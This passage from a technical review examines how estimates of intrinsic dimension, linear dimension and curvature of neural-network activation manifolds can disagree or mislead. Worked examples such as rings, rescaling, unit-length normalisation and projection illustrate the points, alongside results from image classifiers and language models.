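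Local estimates of dimension are low when they use few neighbours, whatever the shape of the cloud. A neighbourhood of 20 points would appear low-dimensional even in a flat cloud that fills 300 dimensions. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) compares local and global measures in recurrent networks and notes that the local measures depend on the number of neighbours. The paper relies instead on the global participation ratio and a 95% threshold, which agreed best with the dimension that theory predicted for those networks.

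The local comparison also doesn't distinguish a curved manifold from a collection of flat pieces. A neighbourhood on one of the 100 rods has dimension 1 and the whole set has dimension 90, but the same might be true of a strongly curved line. Tangent directions can help, because they stay constant along each rod and change abruptly between rods, but turn gradually along a smooth curve. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) measures both local participation ratios and the angles between neighbouring tangent spaces, which is better than using either measure alone.

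### Do the estimators find the intrinsic dimension?

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that TwoNN and similar estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of a network's layers. The argument starts from the fact that nearly every standard layer is Lipschitz, meaning it can't increase the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Self-attention has this property only when its inputs are bounded. A Lipschitz map can't raise the dimension of a set, so the true intrinsic dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer.

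The estimates, however, usually rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer reproduced this rise in image classifiers and in three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The estimates also rose within single image categories, so a mixture of separate manifolds for different categories doesn't explain the rise. A constant bias doesn't explain it either, because the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next.

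They also sampled 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that the estimates fall further below the true dimension as it grows. Ansuini and colleagues had already described their values above about 20 as lower bounds. Underestimating the intrinsic dimension exaggerates the gap between it and the linear dimension, probably most in the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension.

Strictly speaking, the activations of a language model have intrinsic dimension zero. The model has a finite vocabulary and reads finite sequences, so its possible activations form a countable set, and any countable set has dimension zero. The gap would then equal the linear dimension in every layer and would provide no evidence of curvature. The intrinsic dimension of text activations is therefore meaningful only at a stated scale larger than the spacing between them.

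The same point about scale can explain the rising estimates. If 1,000 random points lie on a flat strip 100 units long and 0.01 wide, they are typically about 0.1 apart, so the width hardly affects their distances and TwoNN gives an estimate near 1. A linear layer that stretches the width by a factor of 10,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2. The data are flat and two-dimensional both before and after the stretch. TwoNN can still reasonably measure how many directions matter at the scale of the sample, but a change in the gap from one layer to the next may come from stretching alone.

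Schulte and Rügamer found that estimates of intrinsic dimension rise and fall with the entropy of the variances along the principal axes, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions. If that spread fully determined the estimates, the gap would only compare two summaries of the same variances, with no information about bending.

*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) provides evidence against this extreme view. Quigley took 2,000 word vectors at a time from GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers. He scaled every vector to length 1 and applied the Levina–Bickel estimator, which extends the TwoNN idea to more neighbours, in this case 20. The estimated intrinsic dimension was 26 to 27 for the word vectors and 61 to 71 for Gaussian points with approximately the same covariance, also scaled to length 1.

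The Gaussian points vary in 299 independent directions, so the estimator underestimated their dimension by at least 228. Subtracting its estimate from the linear dimension would therefore give a large gap even for structureless data. But the real vectors and the Gaussian points have about the same linear dimension, so it cancels when we compare their gaps. The gaps still differ by roughly 34 to 45 dimensions, which the covariance can't explain.

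The lower estimate remained after Quigley removed the densest clusters. When Quigley trained word vectors on shuffled text, at most 13% of the difference remained, so the structure depends largely on which words occur together. That structure could still consist of many overlapping flat pieces rather than a curved surface. Even so, a Gaussian comparison of this kind is a much better baseline than a gap of zero.

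### The character-count curve

The gap is easier to interpret when the intrinsic dimension is already known. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, so no estimator is needed.

TwoNN would fail on the 150 averages that Gurnee and colleagues computed. It assumes that points are randomly scattered, but the two nearest neighbours of each average are usually the averages for the counts just above and below, at almost the same distance. If those distances differ by 1%, the estimated dimension is about 100.

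Capturing 95% of the variance in the averages takes six axes, so the gap is 5. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 linear classifiers, one to recognise each count. Six axes account for only 82% of the variance in the classifiers' weights, so the linear dimension depends on which vectors represent the concept. They also studied how Claude represents the number of characters remaining before the line limit, for counts below 40. Two axes account for 92% of the variance in that representation, so the gap is at most 1 at a 90% threshold.

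They argue that the model needs the extra dimensions to tell similar counts apart. Placing 150 well-separated positions along a straight line would require some very long activation vectors. A curve that twists through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a sphere, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours along a loop and repelling the rest. The loop became more curved when they allowed more dimensions or had each point attract fewer neighbours. In this setup, a larger gap between linear and intrinsic dimension goes with more curvature because the sphere keeps the overall size fixed.

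Noise can break this link, as a comparison between models shows. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the measurement in open models, using the layer in each where a linear fit best predicted the count. In Llama-3.1-8B, three axes accounted for 97.1% of the variance in the averages. In Gemma-2-9B, it took four to pass 95%. In GPT-2, six axes accounted for only 81.7%, so its gap at a 95% threshold is the largest of the three.

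The GPT-2 models were also the worst at the task, predicting the line break correctly at most 20% of the time. The best linear fit in GPT-2 accounted for only 36% of the variance in the count, compared with 79% in Llama. T-Tech checked whether the averages rotate consistently in the plane of the first two axes as the count increases. In Llama, 99.2% of the steps were in the same direction. In GPT-2, only 57.7% were, which is not much better than chance. GPT-2's large gap is therefore more likely to come from noise in a weak representation than from stronger curvature.

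## Why the methods disagree on the same activations

A dimension gap is not a reliable sign of curvature. Kaufman and Azencot compared the two across the layers of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the gap at each layer by the intrinsic dimension and found no correlation between this relative gap and the mean absolute principal curvature. The relative gap was large in both of the first two layers, but the curvature was low in the first and much higher in the second. Over the last three layers, the two were weakly inversely related.

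This disagreement is a good reason not to use the gap as a substitute for a curvature estimate, but we learn less from it about the manifold. The dimensions describe how different photographs lie relative to one another, while the curvature describes edited copies of a single photograph, so the two could disagree even with perfect estimators.

The choice of dimension estimator probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In a ResNet50, three estimators gave quite different intrinsic dimensions, but the curvature profile stayed about the same whichever estimate was used. Four ways of summarising the curvature, including the mean absolute sectional curvature, also gave similar trends. However, all four are computed from the same fitted second derivatives, so they would share any error in the fit.

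### Four measures of one short path

Hosseini and colleagues compared turning angle, Menger curvature, participation ratio (which they call effective dimension) and elongation on the same activations from Gemma-2-27B. Elongation is 1 − λ₂/λ₁, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest variances along the principal axes. Each seven-token path consisted of the five words of a new walk on the grid and the two tokens before it.

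With a longer context, all four measures indicated a straighter path. Effective dimension changed by 1.37 standard deviations and elongation by 0.93. Menger curvature adds nothing to the turning angle here, but these two measures could have disagreed with it. Some simple paths of seven points show how:

| Path | Turning angle | Effective dimension | Elongation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random points | 120° | 6 | 0 |
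| Random walk | 90° | 2.3 | 0.74 |
| Evenly spaced around a circle | 51° | 2 | 0 |
| Back and forth along one line | 180° | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line, equal steps | 0° | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows assume a space with very many dimensions. The circle turns less sharply than the random walk but is less elongated, and the back-and-forth path has the largest possible angle but only one dimension. The agreement in Gemma therefore makes it unlikely that a longer context simply bends the path into a loop. It doesn't show that the path follows a smooth curve, because all the measures also shift toward straightening between the first row and the second, and neither of those paths is smooth.

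In the country-capital task, the path through the question became about 2.2 standard deviations less straight after the first example, unlike the path through the formatting. Hosseini and colleagues report only the turning angle for their question-and-answer tasks, so it isn't known whether effective dimension and elongation would show the same difference between question and formatting.

### Two curvature estimates in Gemma 2

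*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) applied two curvature estimates to the same activations from two smaller Gemma 2 models, using 50,000 activations at each of the 68 layers. One estimate is the variance that local PCA leaves unexplained, combined over several neighbourhood sizes. The other is the rotation of the tangent space between nearby points. The correlation between them was 0.98. Both rose through the early layers and then levelled off, whereas the intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

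The correlation is reassuring, but both estimates start from tangent spaces fitted to neighbouring activations, so noise and sparse sampling would affect them in similar ways. A rising intrinsic dimension could also distort both. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* found that uncorrected estimates on spheres of known curvature became less accurate as the dimension increased. This distortion can't fully explain the Gemma profile, because the curvature estimates stayed high after the intrinsic dimension fell.

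Mabrok used the same two kinds of estimate in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and concluded that the manifold is nearly flat, with a broadly stable profile across layers. Both studies found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, so they disagree only about curvature. Their conclusions may be compatible, since a residual fraction of 10⁻⁵ could triple across the layers and still be tiny.

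Zaher and colleagues had about 28 times as many activations per layer as Mabrok, but this difference matters less than one might expect. If the points filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, it would reduce the distance from the centre to the nearest point only from about 0.68 to 0.57 of the radius. Differences in the models, the neighbourhood sizes and the number of directions that local PCA keeps could all matter more.

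Confusing dimension with curvature can lead to wrong predictions. Zaher and colleagues wanted to explain why sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, work better at some layers than at others. In Gemma, dimension and curvature both predicted how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, but they were too strongly correlated to separate.

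In one experiment, autoencoders were trained on 150 artificial manifolds whose dimension and curvature varied independently. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature alone for 9%. For the error that remained with the largest dictionary, curvature accounted for 51% of the variation and dimension for 23%.

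### Conflicting profiles across layers

Published accounts of how curvature changes with depth conflict. Kaufman and Azencot describe two of the earlier ones. Brahma, Wu and She (2015) studied deep belief networks, an early kind of layered network, and concluded that the manifold flattens with depth. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2018) found that variational autoencoders learn almost flat manifolds from images. Ansuini and colleagues inferred from the dimension gap that the last hidden layer of an image classifier is curved. In Kaufman and Azencot's own results, curvature has a long plateau and then rises sharply.

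The difference in measures probably explains part of the conflict with Brahma and colleagues' results. According to Kaufman and Azencot, Brahma and colleagues based their estimates on distances along a graph of neighbouring points, which may be unreliable when data are sparse and high-dimensional. Even when the distances are accurate, a distance-based measure responds mostly to large folds. The path around the ring between two opposite points is 57% longer than the straight line between them. Adding the ripple 0.001 sin(100x) to a straight line makes it only 0.25% longer, although the curvature reaches 10. A network could therefore remove a large fold while adding small wrinkles, which would lower a distance-based measure but raise a direct measure of curvature.

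The data matter too. One of Brahma and colleagues' datasets was a Swiss roll, which Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino also use to contrast intrinsic and extrinsic geometry. Unrolling it can lower its linear dimension from 3 to 2, but its intrinsic curvature is already zero, so "flattening" it can only mean reducing its extrinsic curvature.

Shao and colleagues studied the surface that a decoder produces, not a classifier's activations, so their result doesn't contradict the others. The decoder's own smoothness can make that surface flat.

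Kaufman and Azencot present their results as confirming Ansuini and colleagues' conjecture that the final representation is curved. But Ansuini and colleagues inferred curvature in the last hidden layer, and in Kaufman and Azencot's networks curvature is still fairly low there and rises sharply only between that layer and the output. Kaufman and Azencot also found that the dimension gap didn't track curvature, which undermines the reasoning behind the conjecture.

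The size of the final rise depends on how many normal directions the average includes. A single ring would have the following increase in mean absolute principal curvature, even if its shape and size didn't change:

| Network and data | Width of last hidden layer | Outputs | Increase for an unchanged ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 57-fold |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 512 | 100 | 5.2-fold |
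| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 2.0-fold |

Kaufman and Azencot found the same order, with a sharp rise on CIFAR-10, a smaller one on CIFAR-100 and a mild one on ImageNet. But averaging doesn't fully explain the results, because a ResNet18 trained on 200 classes of small ImageNet pictures had a profile very similar to the CIFAR ones, whereas averaging alone would predict only a 2.6-fold rise.

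The same effect weakens part of the evidence that a larger rise goes with better accuracy. In one experiment, Kaufman and Azencot trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-100 with 10 to 100 classes. Using fewer classes makes the task easier and, if each network had one output per class, also leaves fewer normal directions to average over. These two changes would occur together even if curvature were unrelated to accuracy.

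Other evidence doesn't have this problem. The rise grew as a single ResNet18 was trained, and the network's width was constant. In ResNet50, the rise divided by the average curvature across layers was 14 with standard regularisation and 8 with none, and the regularised network was more accurate.

The last conflict concerns untrained networks. A circle's total turning grew with depth in Poole and colleagues' random networks, but the late layers of Kaufman and Azencot's untrained VGG networks were flat. Poole and colleagues passed a whole circle through tanh, which bends everywhere, while Kaufman and Azencot passed small boxes of edited images through ReLU networks, where a patch stays exactly flat if no crease crosses it. Kaufman and Azencot also measured average curvature, which does not capture growth in total turning. Measuring both a circle and a box of edits in the same networks would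 distinguish between these explanations.

Comparisons that change only the network are easier to interpret, because the differences in curvature come from the architecture and the training. With the same images and curvature estimate, trained and untrained VGG networks had similar curvature profiles for the first half of their depth and then diverged. In untrained ResNets, the curvature was constant until it dropped at the final layer. Training ResNet50 on blends of image pairs, a technique called mixup, reduced curvature about tenfold in most layers.

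### The ring measured every way

Even without noise or any shortage of data, the measures give different numbers for the same shape. The last column of this table multiplies every activation by 10, which turns the ring of radius 10 into one of radius 100:

| Measure | Radius 10 | Activations × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning angle, 12 points | 30° | 30° |
| Turning angle, 120 points | 3° | 3° |
| One minus the cosine of the angle, 12 points | 0.13 | 0.13 |
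| Menger curvature after rescaling steps to length 1, 12 points | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Extrinsic curvature | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mean absolute principal curvature over 4,095 normals | 0.000024 | 0.0000024 |
| Residual fraction within 4 units | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| Total turn around the ring | 360° | 360° |
| Intrinsic curvature | 0 | 0 |
| Linear dimension at 90% of variance | 2 | 2 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 |

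All of these values are correct. Several appear in papers under the name "curvature". For example, He and colleagues use the measure in the third row to define the curvature of a path through a story. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses the variability of Menger curvature along a path. This is zero for the ring, which bends equally everywhere, so a low value doesn't imply a straight path.

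The table lists the true intrinsic dimension. TwoNN would give about 1 for points scattered randomly around the ring but would fail on evenly spaced points, as with the character counts.

The ring also has the same curvature at every scale, which few real shapes do. If it had a ripple of 0.001 sin(100x) along its length, curvature estimated from points one unit apart would still be about 0.1, while curvature calculated from derivatives would be up to about 10. Both would be right at their own scale. This is one reason tiny edits to an image and a sample of different images can give different results at the same layer.

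Di Sipio and colleagues measure turning angles across layers, which can also differ from turning angles across tokens. Suppose each layer moves every token 30 degrees further around a ring, while successive tokens are equally spaced along an axis perpendicular to the ring. Each token's path through the layers turns by 30 degrees at each point, but the path from token to token within a layer is straight.

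### Comparing layers of different sizes

If a layer only multiplies its input by 10, principal curvatures fall tenfold and sectional curvatures fall a hundredfold. For example, a sphere's sectional curvature falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 when its radius increases from 10 to 100. An analyst comparing principal curvatures might conclude that the layer had flattened the manifold, while one comparing turning angles would find no change.

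Dimension estimates usually don't change either. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that changing the radius of a five-dimensional sphere hardly affected any of the eight estimators they tested. They suggest this is because a fixed number of neighbours covers the same share of the sphere at any radius. A neighbourhood of fixed radius would cover a smaller share of a larger sphere. In the table above, the residual fraction within 4 units falls a hundredfold because 4 units is a much smaller part of the larger ring.

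One correction is to multiply each principal curvature by the size of the activation cloud and each sectional curvature by the size squared. If size is the root-mean-square distance from the mean, the corrected principal curvature is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the original ring and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the enlarged one.

Choosing the size is difficult. If the activations also vary in an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 30, the root-mean-square distance rises from 10 to 31.6, and the corrected curvature of the same ring becomes 3.16. A few extreme activations can have a similar effect. Zaher and colleagues found that a small number of unusually long activations could dominate their layer averages, so they trimmed the extremes when measuring reconstruction error. If one activation in a thousand were 1,000 units from the mean, the root-mean-square distance would be about 33, but the median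 would still be 10, so the median is a safer choice. For a curve that represents one concept, the size of the curve is a better choice than the size of the whole cloud.

Rescaling by a single factor cannot correct for unequal stretching. If a layer stretches one axis of the ring tenfold, the ring becomes an ellipse with half-axes of 100 and 10. Its curvature ranges from 0.001 to 1. One axis holds 99% of the variance, so the linear dimension at 90% drops from 2 to 1. The dimension gap disappears, although the next layer could recover the original ring with a single matrix.

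Turning angles don't depend on the size of the curve, but a layer can change them by moving the points along it. If 12 tokens are evenly spaced around a whole ring at one layer and around half of it at the next, the turning angle falls from 30 degrees to about 16, even though the curve is no straighter.

### Scaling activations to unit length

Researchers often preprocess activations before measuring them, and this can change the geometry more than the network does. Scaling every activation to length 1 puts them all on a sphere of radius 1. For example, the line of points (x, 10), with x running from −10 to 10, becomes a quarter of a circle. A plane that misses the origin becomes part of a sphere with a sectional curvature of 1. A ray from the origin collapses to a single point.

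No smooth curve on this sphere can have an extrinsic curvature below 1, because even the straightest path on a sphere bends with the sphere. If κ is the measured curvature, the bending within the sphere is

√(κ² − 1)

This correction removes the sphere's own contribution, but the result still depends on where the activations were relative to the origin. Two rings of radius 10 have the same curvature before scaling, wherever they are centred. If a ring is centred on the origin, scaling turns it into a great circle with κ = 1, which doesn't bend within the sphere, so the corrected value is 0. If its centre is instead 10 units from the origin, perpendicular to the ring's plane, it becomes a smaller circle with κ = 1.41 and a corrected value of 1.

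Subtracting the mean first would make the two rings identical, but the mean depends on which inputs the analyst chose. *How to track your tangent space* argues that the origin isn't arbitrary in a language model, partly because many models use RMSNorm, which rescales each activation according to its distance from zero. Before any learned weights are applied, RMSNorm gives an activation with 4,096 entries a length of 64, so the minimum curvature is 1/64, or about 0.016. The result can therefore depend on whether the analyst records activations before or after RMSNorm.

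Some other measures also depend on the origin. Mackey and colleagues split each activation into a part in the tangent space at that point and a part perpendicular to it, to separate flat structure from curved structure. On a flat piece that starts at the origin, every activation lies in the tangent space, so the perpendicular part is zero. On a ring centred at the origin, the tangent part is zero.

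In the researchers' small network, the tangent part was enough to reproduce the lists, and the perpendicular part was enough for the addition. But moving the ring's centre 10 units within the ring's plane would put a quarter of the mean squared length into the tangent part without changing the ring's shape. The researchers call their tests of other centres preliminary.

### Rescaling coordinates and changing the metric

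He et al. standardise each coordinate within a story to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before measuring the path. This would turn the ellipse with half-axes of 100 and 10 into a circle of radius 1.41, removing the thousandfold variation in its curvature.

Standardising also enlarges small coordinates. Suppose a path goes round the ring of radius 10 in 12 steps, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.01 in all 4,096 coordinates. The measured turning angle is about 34 degrees, close to the true 30. After standardisation, the 4,094 coordinates that contain only noise have as much variance as the two that contain the ring, and the measured angle is 120 degrees. Giving the small coordinates more weight might be desirable if they carry real information, but the angle is then that of a different path.

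A change of metric works in the same way. *Curved Inference* (2025) measures lengths and angles with UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix, which turns a final activation into token scores. This is equivalent to multiplying every activation by U before measuring the curvature, so a direction counts for more if it changes the scores more. Ordinary lengths and angles are also independent of coordinate rotation, which the paper lists as an advantage of its metric, so the real difference is the weighting. The weighting may be useful for studying a model's predictions, but the result isn't comparable with an ordinary curvature.

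Hénaff and colleagues measure distance in brain recordings by discriminability, so the noise determines the metric, and noise correlations between neurons affect the angle. When they ignored these correlations, the curvature estimate changed greatly for many of the recorded paths, rising for some and falling for others.

### Projecting a path onto two components

Plots of activations usually show only the first two or three principal components, which can make a path look much smoother than it is. In Hénaff and colleagues' example of a six-frame video, the average turning angle between frames was 83 degrees in the five-dimensional space that the frames span, but 34 degrees after projection onto two components. The angle of the corresponding V1 responses was 19 degrees both before and after projection, so projection reduced the apparent straightening from 64 degrees to 15.

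The drop is typical of rough paths. A random walk of six points with equal, perpendicular steps turns by 90 degrees at every interior point, but its first two principal components always trace a smooth U-shaped arc with turning angles of 15, 45, 45 and 15 degrees. These average 30 degrees, close to the video's 34. A smooth arc in a plot of principal components is therefore poor evidence of a smooth path in activation space.

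Projection reduces some angles more than others. For one artificial clip, it reduced the V1 angle from 88 degrees in the full space to 80. Subtracting a constant can't correct for this variation, so a comparison between two layers should use either the full space for both or a fixed set of directions chosen in advance.

### Sample size and neighbourhood size

The measured dimension can also depend on how many activations are used. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is strongly biased in small samples. If 100 directions have equal variance, the true participation ratio is 100, but 100 activations give about 50 and 1,000 give about 91. The paper derives a corrected estimator and reports that the estimator's results for brain recordings and a language model don't depend on the sample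 size.

The limit is strictest for single paths. A path of T points spans at most T − 1 dimensions, so the seven-token paths in Gemma could not have an effective dimension above 6. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* counts the components that hold 90% of the variance along a path. The same limit applies to that count, so comparisons of short and long reasoning have to account for the number of sampled points.

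The effect of neighbourhood size on estimated intrinsic dimension depends on the estimator. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), local PCA overestimated the dimension of a torus as neighbourhoods grew, first around the hole and then further out. On other curved surfaces, a maximum-likelihood estimator based on distances gave lower values with larger neighbourhoods.

A gap between linear and intrinsic dimension is evidence of curvature, but overestimating the intrinsic dimension can hide it. A torus in three dimensions has a linear dimension of 3 and an intrinsic dimension of 2, so its gap is 1. If the torus's bending makes local PCA estimate the intrinsic dimension as 3, the measured gap is zero.

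### What each method assumes

The table below assumes that the analyst multiplies all the activations by 10 and enlarges any neighbourhood radius to match.

| Method | Target | Smoothness assumption | Density requirement | Activations × 10 | Typical false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | Change of direction per step | None for the angle; a smooth curve to infer curvature from it | Steps short enough to follow the curve but longer than the noise | Unchanged | About 120° from unrelated points |
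| Network derivatives | Intrinsic curvature, or extrinsic curvature along a chosen curve | Two derivatives, so no ReLU creases | No sample, but known input directions | Intrinsic falls 100-fold, extrinsic 10-fold | Curvature in directions that real inputs never take |
| Fitted surface | Either kind of curvature, for the decoder's surface | Set by the decoder's architecture and topology | Points covering the whole manifold | Intrinsic falls 100-fold, extrinsic 10-fold | Curvature in gaps between the data |
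| Tangent-space rotation | Size of the second fundamental form | One smooth piece with continuous curvature | Many close neighbours around each point | Falls 10-fold per unit of distance | Rotation caused by noise or a wrong value of d |
| Local quadratic fit | Principal curvatures | Three derivatives for a guaranteed error rate | At least d(d + 3)/2 well-spread neighbours | Falls 10-fold | Unstable values from too few distinct positions |
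| Ollivier-Ricci curvature | Ricci curvature | A smooth manifold and accurate distances along it | Very dense, even sampling | Falls 100-fold | Extrinsic bending mistaken for intrinsic curvature |
| Dimension gap | Extra directions that the whole cloud occupies | One manifold, not several pieces | Close neighbours for d, a large sample for the linear dimension | Unchanged | Separate flat pieces mistaken for a curved manifold |
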